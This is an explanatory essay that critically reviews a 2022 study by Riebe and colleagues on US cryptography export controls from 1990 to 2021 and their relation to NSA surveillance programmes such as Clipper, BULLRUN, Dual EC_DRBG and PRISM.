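# Thea Riebe and colleagues on US export control of cryptography and its effects on surveillance

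## The study, its question and its method

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. For decades the United States has restricted the export of encryption products, while its intelligence and police agencies have looked for ways to read what those products protect. In *U.S. Security Policy*, Riebe, Kühn and colleagues (2022) compare these two policies from 1990 to 2021. From 2000 on, the government let companies sell strong encryption abroad in products for the general public. The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign communications, then built large programmes around the same kinds of service. Riebe and colleagues ask why these two developments happened together.

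Riebe and colleagues argue that the looser rules ended up helping surveillance. In their account, lighter treatment of mass communication services helped the companies that run them spread worldwide, and the agencies could then reach people's data through those companies by cooperation, legal pressure or exploiting technical weaknesses.

### From bachelor's thesis to dissertation chapter

Thea Riebe, Philipp Kühn, Philipp Imperatori and Christian Reuter wrote the article at the Technical University of Darmstadt in Germany, in a computer science group called Science and Technology for Peace and Security (PEASEC), which Reuter leads. Riebe studied peace and conflict research before doing her doctorate there, and according to PEASEC she still works in the group as a postdoctoral researcher.

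The project goes back to Imperatori's bachelor's thesis on US encryption policy. The thesis won one of two second prizes in the 2019 Weizenbaum student awards, according to the contents list of *FIfF-Kommunikation* (2020), the magazine of FIfF, a German association of computer scientists concerned with peace and social responsibility, which gives the awards. According to Hügel's prize speech, *Laudatio für den 2. Preis*, the thesis hypothesised that if the security agencies could not openly impose a legal right of access to encrypted messages, they would give up strict regulation of encryption and compromise it secretly instead. In this account, companies appear chiefly as opponents of the NSA, trying to win back their customers' trust after Edward Snowden leaked the agency's documents in 2013.

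Imperatori, Riebe and Reuter published a short German article in FIfF-Kommunikation alongside the speech. In it they already asked why the restrictions eased from 2000, and they questioned how liberal the policy had become. The journal article of February 2022 extended the history to 2021 and gave the companies a larger role, both as channels for surveillance and as obstacles to it.

Riebe (2023) reprinted the article as chapter 11 of her dissertation, *Technology Assessment of Dual-Use ICTs*, where it is one of eight studies on information and communication technologies (ICTs) with both good and dangerous uses. She also listed each author's contribution. Riebe had the initial idea and wrote the introduction, the review of earlier research and most of the discussion. Imperatori drafted the research design and the hypothesis, searched the literature and wrote the first version of the results,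 which Riebe and Kühn then extended. The historical record at the centre of the article is therefore largely Imperatori's work. Kühn contributed the discussion of new cryptography, and Reuter advised throughout.

### Keys, exports and access

Riebe and colleagues measure the strength of encryption by key length, the number of bits in the key. An attacker who knows the method but lacks the key can try every possible key in turn. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each added bit doubles the work. A 56-bit key, the threshold in the US export rules, has about 7 × 10¹⁶ possible values. A 128-bit key, the length that specialists recommend, has 2⁷² times as many, or about 5 × 10²¹ times.

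These figures apply to symmetric encryption, which uses the same key to lock and unlock a message. Asymmetric encryption uses a pair of keys, one public and one private, and needs longer keys for the same protection. According to Riebe and colleagues, a 128-bit symmetric key is about as strong as a 3,072-bit key in the widely used RSA system or a 256-bit key in systems based on elliptic curves.

A key length that is safe today may become unsafe as computers get faster. The authors' example is DES, a US encryption standard of the 1970s that was easy to crack by 1998. (They say its key has 40 bits, but it has 56.) Key length also measures resistance only to attacks that guess the key. As the authors concede, a cipher can have a design flaw, a programmer can implement a sound cipher badly, and an intruder on the user's computer can read the message before the software encrypts it. This is a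 serious qualification for a study of surveillance, since an agency that can use any of these methods doesn't need to guess the key.

An export control is a rule that requires a licence, a review or a report before an item or a technology goes abroad. The United States keeps two main lists. The State Department's Munitions List covers military goods, and the Commerce Department's Commerce Control List covers goods with both civilian and military uses. The list an item was on affected how long an application could take. In the mid-1990s the Commerce Department had to decide within 120 days, while the State Department had no deadline. Forty-two states coordinate their lists through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which is not legally binding. According to the FIfF-Kommunikation article, "export" included putting encryption code on a website that foreigners could reach and sending an encrypted e-mail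 to a colleague abroad. These limits never applied to use inside the United States. The rules have come to treat mass-market products, those sold or offered to the general public, more lightly than others.

Under key escrow, someone holds a copy of the key, or a means of recovering it, so that the authorities can decrypt the data. A backdoor is a deliberate weakness that lets someone other than the user read the data. The two terms are worth distinguishing, though Riebe and colleagues sometimes do not, because escrow can be public and subject to court orders, while a backdoor usually depends on secrecy. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the recipient can decrypt a message, so the company that carries it cannot read it or hand over its content. A surveillance intermediary, a term Riebe and colleagues take from the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, is a company that holds or carries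 people's communications and so stands between them and a state that wants access. The article describes such companies both helping the state and resisting it.

### Why encryption counts as dual-use

American rules control most encryption as a "dual-use" good, a term with no settled meaning. *Dual-use, quantum technologies, and responsible innovation* (2026) traces the term to a 1993 text on weapons of mass destruction, which used it for technologies and products that also had legitimate applications. By 2004 the US National Research Council was using it for technology meant for civilian purposes that armed forces could also use.

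Biologists and ethicists developed a different sense of dual use. Evans (2014), in *Dual-use decision making*, finds that this literature has no consistent terminology but shares a focus on how likely people are to use a piece of research in beneficial or harmful ways. One proposal he discusses, from the ethicists Seumas Miller and Michael Selgelid, treats dual use as a matter of degree and roughly estimates the danger by multiplying the probability of a bad outcome by how bad it would be. Schmid, Riebe and Reuter, in *Dual-Use and Trustworthy?* (2022), observe that recent debate has been moving towards this vocabulary of benefit and harm.

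The philosopher John Forge wanted a narrower definition of "dual use" because almost anything could have some bad use and nobody can regulate everything. In *A Note on the Definition of "Dual Use"*, Forge (2009) ties the term to weapons. Knowledge, a technology or an object is dual-use if weapons were not its original main purpose but there is a high enough risk that someone will use it to design or produce a weapon, or a great enough threat that someone will use it in an improvised one. Ammonium nitrate, a common fertiliser that also explodes, qualifies where bomb-makers are active. The classification depends on time and place. Forge notes that a pair of scissors is dual-use at an airport security gate but not once its owner has left the baggage hall. The classification also rests on a value judgement, since Forge counts every new weapon as a bad use, including one that a friendly state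 builds for its own defence.

Riebe sorts the definitions by whom they are meant to protect. Definitions based on military use or weapons serve national security, the safety of the state. The definition based on benefit and harm serves human security, the safety of people, which a state can itself endanger.

Riebe and colleagues ask why encryption is classed as dual-use. Nuclear components, biotechnological instruments and certain chemical tools are on the control lists because they could go into a weapon. Encryption, they argue, is unlikely to become part of any weapon, improvised or otherwise, and it does not seem to fit the definition by benefit and harm either. They find the explanation in security policy. Restricting encryption preserves investigators' access to communications, and officials weigh the danger of losing that access, which James Comey, then director of the FBI, called "going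 dark" in 2014, against the danger of insecure computers.

The article's introduction presents the dual-use label for encryption as more of an anomaly than it is. Two years earlier, in FIfF-Kommunikation, three of the four authors had used encryption to illustrate the sense of the term they now set aside. They noted that it can hide the plans of criminals and combatants from the authorities, and that it can protect online trade and private life. The older definition by civilian and military use also fits, since armed forces encrypt their communications too. In her dissertation, Riebe suggests that even Forge's definition could justify the controls, because the US government defended them as part of the war on terror. Encryption does pose a different kind of danger from goods such as centrifuge parts, which a state controls because of what a buyer could build with them. The state controls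 encryption largely because it limits what the state can see.

### Two policies in three periods

Riebe and colleagues ask why the regulation of cryptography was "liberalized for mass communication services from 2000" while surveillance policy focused on similar services. They add that the liberalization came before most of the large social media companies existed, which makes it even odder.

To answer this question, Riebe and colleagues follow both policies through three periods and describe each under the same four headings: whom the policy targeted, which organisations carried it out, what measures they used, and how cryptography and its use were changing. Much of the argument depends on the first heading. In the 1990s, surveillance policy targeted the companies that manufactured equipment. In both later periods, the study lists the targets as US and foreign citizens, and companies in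 their role as intermediaries.

| Period in the text | What marks it, according to the authors | Matching column in the summary tables |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–2001 | Key escrow as the government's main strategy | 1990s |
| 2001–2013 | Mass surveillance after the attacks of September 11; the rise of social media | 2010s |
| 2013–2021 | The aftermath of the Snowden leaks; the spread of end-to-end encryption | 2020s |

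The authors' two summary tables have columns headed "1990s", "2010s" and "2020s", which do not match these periods and leave out the 2000s. The reprint in the dissertation keeps these headings. BULLRUN, the secret NSA programme against encryption, appears under "2010s", although the authors date its start to 2000. Anyone who uses the tables without the text will date much of the history about ten years too late. It is safest to read the columns as the first, second and third periods.

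Both boundaries between the periods, September 2001 and the Snowden leaks of 2013, are events in the history of surveillance. The export reform that the research question is about took effect in 2000 and does not mark a boundary. It falls near the end of the first period, while the programmes that Riebe and colleagues want to relate it to come after the 2001 boundary.

For the regulations, the authors used legal texts and scholarly publications that they found mainly through Google Scholar and Springer Link. Their summary of NSA activity starts from Caspar Bowden's 2013 study for the European Parliament. For the individual programmes, they used only press reports containing at least three of the four keywords "Snowden", "Encryption", "BULLRUN" and "NSA". They do not report how many documents this produced or how they resolved conflicts between them. In an overview of her dissertation's methods,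 Riebe gives the sample size as three, apparently meaning the three periods. The keywords bias the evidence towards coverage of the Snowden leaks, so a programme that those leaks did not reveal had little chance of entering the study. The authors warn that they know very little about current programmes or about whether those exposed in 2013 continue.

### What such a comparison can show

Riebe lists the study as a "longitudinal two-case causal analysis", but in the article she and her colleagues more modestly call it exploratory, using the typology of Gerring and Cojocaru (2016) in *Selecting Cases for Intensive Analysis*. In an exploratory study, the researcher begins with a known outcome, *Y*, and looks for an *X* that may have caused it. Gerring and Seawright (2022), in *Case Selection*, describe such work as detailed but preliminary, and distinguish it from research meant to confirm a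 hypothesis. Its strength is that it can reveal connections that separate histories of trade law and of espionage would miss, such as the possible role of export policy in helping to create the companies through which agencies later gathered data.

The design is poorly suited to ruling out other causes. The two cases are policies of one government in the same years, and the growth of the internet, the attacks of 2001 and the rise of the large platforms affected both. If both policies changed, either may have influenced the other, or something else may have changed both. A second country would have helped, ideally one that relaxed its export rules without building surveillance on the American scale. The reform of 2000 also has an obvious rival explanation. Hügel attributes it to the wish to keep the American encryption industry ahead in the world market, in which case surveillance need not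 have influenced the decision.

Riebe and colleagues ask for a reason but answer with a consequence. They argue that intelligence agencies benefited from the rules because people all over the world took up services without strong encryption, and because the companies behind those services would provide data. Both points could be true even if nobody in the government of 2000 had foreseen either. Evidence of intent would have to come from the officials who wrote the reform, in memoranda, testimony or interviews from around that year. The study's search for material on the NSA was unlikely to find such evidence because it used keywords from 2013.

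## What the export rules show

At the end of their article, Riebe and colleagues set out the history of the US rules in a table. For each date they give the key length above which the government controlled an encryption product, the product's legal status and the main changes in the law. In condensed form:

| Date | Controls apply above | Status | Main change listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1992 | 0 bits | Weapon | Every export needs a licence |
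| 1992 | 40 bits | Weapon, partly dual-use | Nine types of product count as dual-use |
| 1996 | 40 bits | Dual-use | Technical review for mass-market products, escrow conditions for others |
| 1998 | 56 bits | Dual-use | More flexible key lengths for banks and medical users |
| 2000 | 56 bits | Dual-use | Mass-market products of any key length may go abroad |
| 2010 | 56 bits | Dual-use | Registration and a self-report replace many technical reviews |
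| 2019 | 56 bits | Dual-use | Many exceptions for all kinds of encryption |
| 2021 | 128 bits | Dual-use | Companies support legal access to user data |

The order of events is right. Several details are wrong, though, and some of them matter for the question of why the rules loosened.

### From the Munitions List to 56 bits

The nine types of product exempted from the weapons rules in 1992 included cash machines, anti-virus software and personalised smart cards, which use encryption for a narrow purpose. The 40-bit limit came from a deal made that year between the NSA, the Commerce Department and RSA Data Security, a maker of encryption software. According to Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, the deal gave quick approval to products that used either of two RSA ciphers with keys of up to 40 bits. A personal computer could crack such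 a key in about a month. Even encryption this weak would have hurt the NSA if it were widespread, because an interception system has a fraction of a second to decide whether a message is worth recording. Riebe and colleagues say in their main text that the government tolerated some 56-bit products in 1992, but their own table gives 40 bits, which Diffie and Landau's account supports.

On 15 November 1996, President Clinton ordered non-military encryption moved from the Munitions List to the Commerce Control List. Riebe and colleagues attribute the move to Executive Order 13026, but the instruction is in a White House memorandum of the same day, *Encryption Export Policy* (1996). The Department of State's *Amendment to the International Traffic In Arms Regulations* (1996) put it into effect on 30 December, keeping only encryption designed or adapted for military use on the Munitions List.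 The article's introduction says encryption's status as a weapon ended in 1994, which is two years too early.

The executive order set unusually strict conditions for encryption once it was on the new list. For other dual-use goods, the Commerce Department weighs whether foreign firms already sell the same thing. Clinton (1996), in *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products*, freed the department from that duty for encryption, on the ground that the relevant facts were classified. He also gave the Justice Department a vote on the boards that review licences. The memorandum allowed encryption to return to the Munitions List if Congress passed a new export law that was too weak to control it. According to Diffie and Landau, the State Department staff who had handled encryption moved to Commerce with the job, and people in the field expected little to change.

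The escrow conditions appeared in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), the Commerce Department's matching rule. Dinh (1998) explains how they worked in *The U.S. Encryption Export Policy*. Mass-market software with keys of up to 40 bits could be exported after a single review. A company could export 56-bit products without escrow for two years if it committed to building a key recovery system. Anything stronger needed key recovery from the start. Riebe and colleagues state in their table that exports "of all security levels" required a backdoor, but this overlooks the 40-bit exception and treats a publicly announced escrow scheme as a secret weakness.

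This arrangement broke down before the two years were up. In September 1998 the government agreed to loosen export controls on products with keys of up to 56 bits. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's summary, a rule that December also eased exports to US subsidiaries, insurers, medical users, online merchants and foreign commercial firms. The new threshold was a small concession, because it made DES, which uses 56-bit keys, easier to export in the same year that, by the article's own account, DES became easy to crack. The article obscures this by getting the key length of DES wrong.

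### Mass-market products since 2000

The major change came on 14 January 2000, in a rule that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2000), a digital rights group, published a copy of. The rule required a technical review before sale, simplified reporting after export, and had the government check strong encryption going to foreign governments. Key length stopped being a major factor. A "retail" product, one sold widely and in volume without customisation for each buyer, could be exported after a review that the government was supposed to finish within 30 days.

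Riebe and colleagues' table also lists a licence exception for mass-market products of up to 64 bits in 2000, which seems to contradict the entry that allows any key length. The 64-bit limit has a separate origin in the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose member states agreed in 1998 to stop controlling mass-market encryption up to that length, according to Diffie and Landau. Products with longer keys could then be exported from the United States under the retail provisions.

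The more serious problem is the phrase "mass communication services" in the research question. The article's abstract refers to loosening "only for mass communication services", which is a narrower and more deliberate favour than the government granted. The rule of 2000 classified products by how companies sold them and who bought them. A web browser or an e-mail program could qualify as retail, but the definition excluded products intended to protect communications infrastructure. Other products also benefited. The same rule made special provision for published source code, and the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), issued that October, eased exports to the European Union and eight other countries.

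In 2010 the Commerce Department replaced the review of many less sensitive products with a company registration and an annual report. The report listed products and their classifications, though Riebe and colleagues call it a report of export sales. The department dropped the registration in 2016. In March 2021, some months before Riebe and colleagues submitted their article, it ended the annual report for many mass-market products. It also ended the e-mail notice required for publishing encryption source code, unless the code used non-standard cryptography. The article still gives the e-mail notice as a condition for open-source software.

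As amended in 2021, the rules let companies export most mass-market encryption without a licence or a report. Companies can classify many other products themselves and report them once a year. More sensitive products, such as equipment for large networks, still need a formal classification request and a 30-day wait, and many sales of them to foreign governments need a licence. Embargoes apply to all products. The rules still distinguish between ordinary products and infrastructure, and between private and government customers, as they did in 2000.

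### A threshold below every adequate cipher

Lengthening a key from 40 to 56 bits multiplies an attacker's work by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, and lengthening it from 56 to 128 bits multiplies the work by another 2⁷². A machine that could try every 56-bit key in one second would try every 40-bit key in about 15 microseconds, but would need about 150 trillion years to try every 128-bit key.

The threshold for export controls has stayed at 56 bits since 1998. The US standards agency, NIST, recommends a strength of at least 112 bits for data that needs protection until 2030 and 128 bits after that. Riebe and colleagues argue that all encryption that meets this recommendation therefore formally falls under the controls, and what a company may export depends on the exceptions.

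That much is right, and it is the most useful point in their history of the rules. But Riebe and colleagues also judge the policy "restrictive rather than liberal" because the threshold lags so far behind. The threshold alone doesn't show this, since a government can list everything and then exempt nearly all of it. By their own account, only a few forms of encryption remained that a company could not export. The low threshold does give officials the legal power to ask for reviews and reports, and to withdraw an exception without first extending the list.

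The table's 128-bit threshold for 2021 is a mistake. The article's main text repeats it but also gives the limits as 56 bits for symmetric and 512 bits for asymmetric encryption. Vella (2017), in *Is There a Common Understanding of Dual-Use*, and Saper (2013), in *International Cryptography Regulation and the Global Information Economy*, give the same limits. Riebe and colleagues may have confused the control threshold with the recommended key length. The legal change they list for 2021, access to user data with the companies' support, isn't an export rule. It seems to refer to two 2020 bills that the article describes as still under discussion.

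When someone finds a mathematical attack on the cipher itself, longer keys don't help, and the algorithm may have to be replaced. On 30 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems, a type of mathematical problem that ciphers meant to resist quantum computers rely on. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (2026), found in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* that the attack does not break the US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA, but expects it to improve.

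### The European rules

As Saper describes them, the United States and the European Union both leave people free to use encryption domestically, and both restrict exports along the lines of the Wassenaar list. The EU lets encryption move freely between its members and applies light rules to exports to a few close partners. It never adopted the American plan for escrow, which the European Commission objected to in the 1990s on grounds of privacy, vulnerability, effectiveness and cost.

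Vella finds the American rules stricter than the Wassenaar Arrangement requires. Wassenaar generally exempts publicly available software, but the United States does not apply that exemption to information security. The United States also keeps anti-terrorism controls on products that its main encryption controls leave out, so even a weak or mass-market product may need a licence for export to a country it lists as a supporter of terrorism. The EU has no equivalent controls, but its members can block an export on human rights grounds. Dutch officials, for instance, looked more closely at encryption bound for Lebanon. Vella also judges the European rules clearer about what they cover.

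The timing matters most for Riebe and colleagues' question. In June 2000 the EU's Council of Ministers announced the end of controls on encryption exports within the Union and to its close partners. The US government followed on 17 July, which Diffie and Landau describe as a response. European governments had intelligence agencies too, so the comparison can't rule out a surveillance motive. But it does show that a large trading bloc could loosen its rules without first trying to impose escrow.

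### Why the government loosened the rules

Riebe and colleagues give several reasons for the liberalisation of export controls. In their history of the 1990s, they stress the growth of the commercial internet, where businesses needed encryption and wanted to sell it abroad. Later they write that the growing use of end-to-end encryption between 2001 and 2013 led to liberalisation, but the main reform came in 2000, before that period began. In their conclusion, they emphasise the benefits for surveillance instead.

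Diffie and Landau make a better case for a surveillance motive than the article does. They call the rules of 2000 a clever compromise between business and the intelligence community, and point out that the retail category excluded national communication systems, the main target of American interception. They also explain why the intelligence agencies resisted less as the decade went on. The government had publicly defended its controls by citing terrorists, drug dealers and paedophiles, so its proposals shifted towards the access police wanted, to one suspect's messages under a court order, and away from the broad interception the agencies wanted.

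This could explain why the agencies accepted the reform, but not why they would have sought it. Strong encryption in every exported browser and e-mail program made interception harder. An agency that wanted American products to spread without losing access to their traffic would have done better with the 40-bit limit. The rules themselves contain no sign that officials expected companies to make up for the lost access by handing over data.

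The White House's stated reasons in 1996 were the growing civilian use of encryption, the economic importance of the market and its belief that Commerce Department controls would protect national security well enough. The preamble to the 2000 rule lists law enforcement, national security, privacy and electronic commerce. Official statements like these tend to present every interest as satisfied, so they are weak evidence of which one prevailed.

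The old policy had serious defenders, including Dinh, who argued in 1998 that export with key recovery offered the best available balance between privacy, trade and security. The policy did not restrict encryption inside the country, it let companies that arranged for recovery export encryption of any strength, and businesses had their own reasons to keep spare keys in case an employee lost one. Dinh answered the objection that criminals would avoid such products by noting that they still used telephones despite knowing about wiretaps. The industry also seemed to be adapting, as the Commerce Department received more than 1,000 licence applications in the first eight months and 33 companies had submitted key recovery plans by August 1997.

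Dinh's case is weak because it depended on other countries' cooperation, which the EU had already refused. Dinh conceded that foreign criminals could use foreign products and that the controls might fail in the long run, but defended them as a stopgap while the police learned to cope. The evidence of harm was also thin. Encryption frustrated the FBI's court-approved surveillance in five cases in 1995 and twelve in 1996.

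A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, according to Diffie and Landau, and making a secure version for Americans and a weaker one for everyone else was expensive. The export rules therefore kept strong encryption out of products sold in the United States too. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, warned that American firms could lose $60 billion in sales. William Reinsch, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, replied that nobody had empirical evidence of grave losses.

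Congress then gave the industry leverage. A bill called SAFE (Security and Freedom through Encryption) would have reduced the president's discretion over encryption exports. Its early versions lacked the votes to survive a veto, but in 1999 it passed all five House committees with jurisdiction and was on its way to the floor when Vice President Al Gore announced the new policy. Diffie and Landau argue that the administration gave in to keep control of the details, which a statute would have taken away. They add that Gore, who was running for president, needed Silicon Valley's support. Both worked for Sun Microsystems, whose executives had campaigned against the controls, so they were not neutral. But the sequence of events is documented, and it explains the timing of the reform better than any other account.

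Foreign competition made the controls look pointless. Foley (2019) notes in *Regulating Contested Reality* that foreign firms could build their own versions of American ciphers such as DES from published descriptions. Dinh cites a count of more than 1,000 encryption products worldwide, 435 of them from outside the United States. In 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University found 805 foreign products from 35 countries. Bruce Schneier, Kathleen Seidel and Saranya Vijayakumar repeated the exercise in 2016 and found 865 products, 546 of them foreign. These are separate surveys, so the numbers give only a rough idea of the trend, and the last one comes too late to explain a decision made in 1999. The counts do show that a determined buyer could go elsewhere, but Dinh objects, with some force, that they don't show whether the foreign products were good enough to take customers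 from American firms.

The export rules were also under threat in the courts. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued for the right to publish the source code of a cipher online without a licence. In August 1997 a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that the licensing rules were an unlawful restraint on speech because they set no standards for a decision and no time limit once an application had reached the president. An appeals court agreed in 1999 but withdrew its opinion for a rehearing by a larger panel, which never took place. Because of the new rules, the government could ask the courts to drop the case and so avoid a possible defeat in the Supreme Court.

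Vella also credits the lawsuit with the earlier move to the Commerce list. The 1996 order fits that claim, since Clinton insisted in it that the government controlled software because of what it does, not because of any information it conveys. The litigation is the best explanation for the special treatment of published source code, but a less convincing one for the treatment of finished retail products. As Dinh noted, the judge objected to the procedure, which the government could have fixed while keeping its policy.

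Open-source software made the controls hard to enforce even without a court ruling. The rules were designed for programs that an identifiable company made and packaged. Diffie and Landau point out that when programmers around the world write a system together, an American can leave out the encryption and a foreigner can add it. They also mention pressure from inside the government. The armed forces wanted to save money by buying ordinary commercial software, but manufacturers had little reason to build strong encryption into it while they couldn't export the result.

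The bill in Congress explains the timing of the reform, the Bernstein case explains the rules on source code, and European policy explains the further step of July 2000. These explanations are compatible, and none of them depends on a plan to improve surveillance. Diffie and Landau do give surveillance a role, but one that Riebe and colleagues don't consider. In the late 1990s Europeans learned about ECHELON, an interception network run by the United States and its English-speaking allies, and many suspected that it was used for commercial spying. European governments that had disagreed about encryption now agreed that they needed it for protection against American eavesdropping, and their policies moved away from Washington's. If that is right, the discovery of American surveillance by other countries helped to loosen the export rules.

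## What is known of the surveillance programmes

### The Clipper chip

US export controls did not apply to encryption sold within the country. This became a problem for the government in 1992, when the telephone company AT&T announced a device that would plug into an ordinary telephone and encrypt calls with DES. Officials worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. Blaze (2011) writes in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that the NSA hurriedly drew up a replacement, and that AT&T agreed to use it after the government promised to buy a large number of the devices. The White House announced the replacement, the Clipper chip, in April 1993.

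An encrypted call, and a wiretap on it, worked like this:

1. The two telephones agreed on a session key, an 80-bit number for that call alone.
2. The chips encrypted the conversation with Skipjack, a secret NSA cipher. Its 80-bit key has 2²⁴ times as many possible values as a DES key, or about 17 million times.
3. Each chip also sent a 128-bit Law Enforcement Access Field. This contained the chip's serial number, a short checksum and a copy of the session key, which the chip had encrypted with its own device key. A "family key" common to all the chips encrypted the whole field. The receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had a valid field.
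4. Investigators who had tapped the line decrypted the field with the family key and read the serial number.
5. With a court order, they asked two escrow agents, NIST and a division of the Treasury, for their shares of that chip's device key. The two shares together produced the device key, which unlocked the session key and so the call.

The export rules created an incentive to adopt Clipper. Companies could sell Clipper products abroad freely, but had little hope of a licence to export any other encryption as strong.

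Almost nobody wanted a device with the Clipper chip. Riebe and colleagues put the number sold or installed at 10,000 to 15,000, most of which the government bought to encourage manufacturers. According to Monteiro (2026), in *Security Is Not Enough*, the Department of Justice alone bought 9,000 at about $1,000 each. AT&T remained the only company to make a full product.

In 1994 Blaze, who worked in AT&T's own research laboratory, found that the check on the access field was too weak. A user could make a chip accept a false field, which kept Skipjack's protection but gave investigators nothing useful. The flaw did not expose anyone's messages. In its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*, NIST conceded that a user could defeat the access feature with enough time and effort. It argued that anyone who wanted to avoid wiretaps would find it easier to use a different device, but this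 weakened the case for a voluntary system meant to catch criminals.

In *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, Jarvis and Martin doubt that Blaze's finding ended the escrow policy, and they name Riebe and colleagues among those who overstate the finding's importance. Jarvis and Martin approached 55 people and interviewed 11, including former officials, industry figures and privacy campaigners. Most blamed the policy's failure on technology companies' fear that foreign customers would refuse products to which the US government held the keys. The hope of a common international system also ended in 1997, when the OECD and the European Commission declined to support escrow. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, disagreed most clearly, saying that the court rulings on encryption mattered most and that he did not see industry as a big influence.

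The recollections of eleven people more than twenty years later are weak evidence for a ranking of causes, especially as some of them have reputations to protect. Jarvis and Martin's argument from timing also has a weakness. They point out that the government was still pursuing escrow three years after Blaze's paper, but by then it had moved on to key recovery schemes in software, so the paper could have damaged the chip without ending the policy. Their commercial explanation does fit the sales figures, though. It also bears on Riebe and colleagues' question, because the companies that fought escrow to protect their foreign sales were pressing for looser export rules for the same reason.

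### BULLRUN and Dual EC_DRBG

Riebe and colleagues contrast Clipper with BULLRUN, the NSA's secret programme against encryption. Their comparison, in condensed form:

| | Clipper and its standard | BULLRUN |
|---|---|---|
| Start and disclosure | 1993 and 1993 | 2000 and 2013 |
| Communications covered | United States | Worldwide |
| Method | New government cipher with built-in access | Breaking and manipulating existing encryption |
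| Safeguard | Two agencies release the key on a court order | None |
| Main beneficiary | Prosecutors | National security |
| Result | Failed | Effective |

The contrast between an open scheme and a secret one is accurate. The geographic contrast is less clear, because the government also meant Clipper products for export. The starting date of 2000 is an inference, which Jarvis and Martin trace to a British intelligence document of 2010 that described an aggressive NSA effort over "the past decade". They treat the actual date as unknown. They suggest that the NSA may have invested more in covert access because it had lost the public argument. This is close to the hypothesis of Imperatori's bachelor's thesis, and it implies that the looser rules were an obstacle the agency had to get around.

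Press reports based on Snowden's documents described three main methods: influencing encryption standards, using supercomputers to break ciphers, and working with technology companies and internet providers. One part of this work, the SIGINT (signals intelligence) Enabling Project, had a budget of $250 million a year. One of its stated aims was to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems" that would still look secure to customers and other adversaries. The NSA also intercepted American routers and servers on their way to foreign buyers, installed surveillance tools and resealed the boxes, a form of access that export rules on key length do not affect.

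The best-known case is Dual EC_DRBG, a method of generating random numbers. Encryption software needs them to make keys, and someone who can predict them may be able to reconstruct a key of any length. The NSA wrote the method and promoted it as a standard, which NIST and then the International Organization for Standardization adopted. In 2007 researchers found a weakness in it. Microsoft and the OpenSSL project offered it as an option in some of their software, but the security company RSA made it the default in its BSAFE toolkit. In 2013 Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under a contract to make it the default. RSA denied that it had knowingly weakened its products. Riebe and colleagues call the arrangement "key escrow", which is misleading because no outside agent held keys and no court controlled their release.

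The NSA probably built a backdoor into the standard. Riebe and colleagues state this as fact, but the public evidence is less direct. The *New York Times* reported that secret memos appeared to confirm the backdoor, but it did not release them. Budish, Burkert and Gasser, in *Encryption Policy and Its International Impacts*, conclude that the agency's motives "cannot be determined", and Monteiro writes only of a suspected deliberate vulnerability.

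The same difficulty affects most of what is known about BULLRUN. Outsiders have seen only selected pages and journalists' summaries, and the NSA had good reason to make its own $250 million project sound successful. The "effective" rating in the table therefore rests largely on the agency's own assessment. The documents do not show how much intelligence came from weakened encryption and how much from stolen keys, malware or ordinary legal orders. They also stop in 2013, so Riebe and colleagues admit that they know little about current programmes.

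### PRISM and its legal basis

That admission is too pessimistic about PRISM, the programme most important to their argument. PRISM began in 2007 and collected e-mails, chats, photos, files and internet calls from American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Apple, Yahoo and Facebook. According to a leaked document, it yielded more than 77,000 intelligence reports. Journalists first reported that the programme had "direct access" to the companies' systems, and Google and Apple denied taking part.

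Budish and colleagues identify the legal authority as Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, and report that the NSA is believed to have persuaded some companies to cooperate and compelled others. Section 702 lets the agencies require American providers to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. A company can obey such an order without giving the NSA unrestricted access to its servers, so the companies' denials do little to settle whether they handed over communications.

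Section 702 of FISA is a public law, so information about it does not depend on leaks. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) gives an official estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025. The law lapsed on 12 June 2026. Existing court orders allow collection to continue until 17 March 2027, while Congress argues over renewal and a warrant requirement, according to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026). None of this shows what any one company hands over, but it does establish that collection through companies continued after the Snowden leaks.

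### Encryption by default and the fight over access

The leaks gave American companies a commercial reason to make their customers' data unreadable even to themselves. Analysts predicted that the companies would lose between $35 billion and $180 billion in revenue. In late 2014 Apple, Google and WhatsApp announced stronger encryption by default. According to figures cited by Monteiro, TLS, the standard encryption between a browser and a website, protected 40% of web traffic in 2016 and 80% in 2019.

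TLS hampers an agency that taps cables, as the NSA did in its Upstream programme, but the company that receives the data can still read it and hand it over. End-to-end encryption also prevents the company from reading the content. But the company usually keeps account details and connection records, and can hand over a readable backup if it holds the key.

In 2015 and 2016, the FBI went to court to make Apple write software that would disable a protection on locked iPhones, including one that had belonged to an attacker in San Bernardino, California. Apple refused. The FBI then got into that phone with outside help, so the courts never settled whether Apple had to comply.

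Riebe and colleagues refer to two bills from 2020 as "new laws" in one place and as still under discussion in another, but neither became law. The EARN IT bill would have exposed online services to lawsuits and state criminal charges over child abuse material posted by their users, and critics expected this to discourage end-to-end encryption. The Washington Times (2022) reported that the 2020 version passed the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously, then met opposition from both left and right. Its sponsors reintroduced it in 2022 and 2023. The last version left committee but never reached a floor vote, and it expired on 3 January 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Eliminating Abusive and Rampant Neglect of Interactive Technologies (EARN IT Act)*.

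The more direct Lawful Access to Encrypted Data bill would have required large providers to be able to decrypt data when presented with a warrant, which rules out end-to-end encryption. It lapsed when the 2019–2020 Congress ended. A related bill on child abuse material, the STOP CSAM bill, was on the Senate calendar in October 2025, according to Lawfare's *Section 230 Legislation Tracker*.

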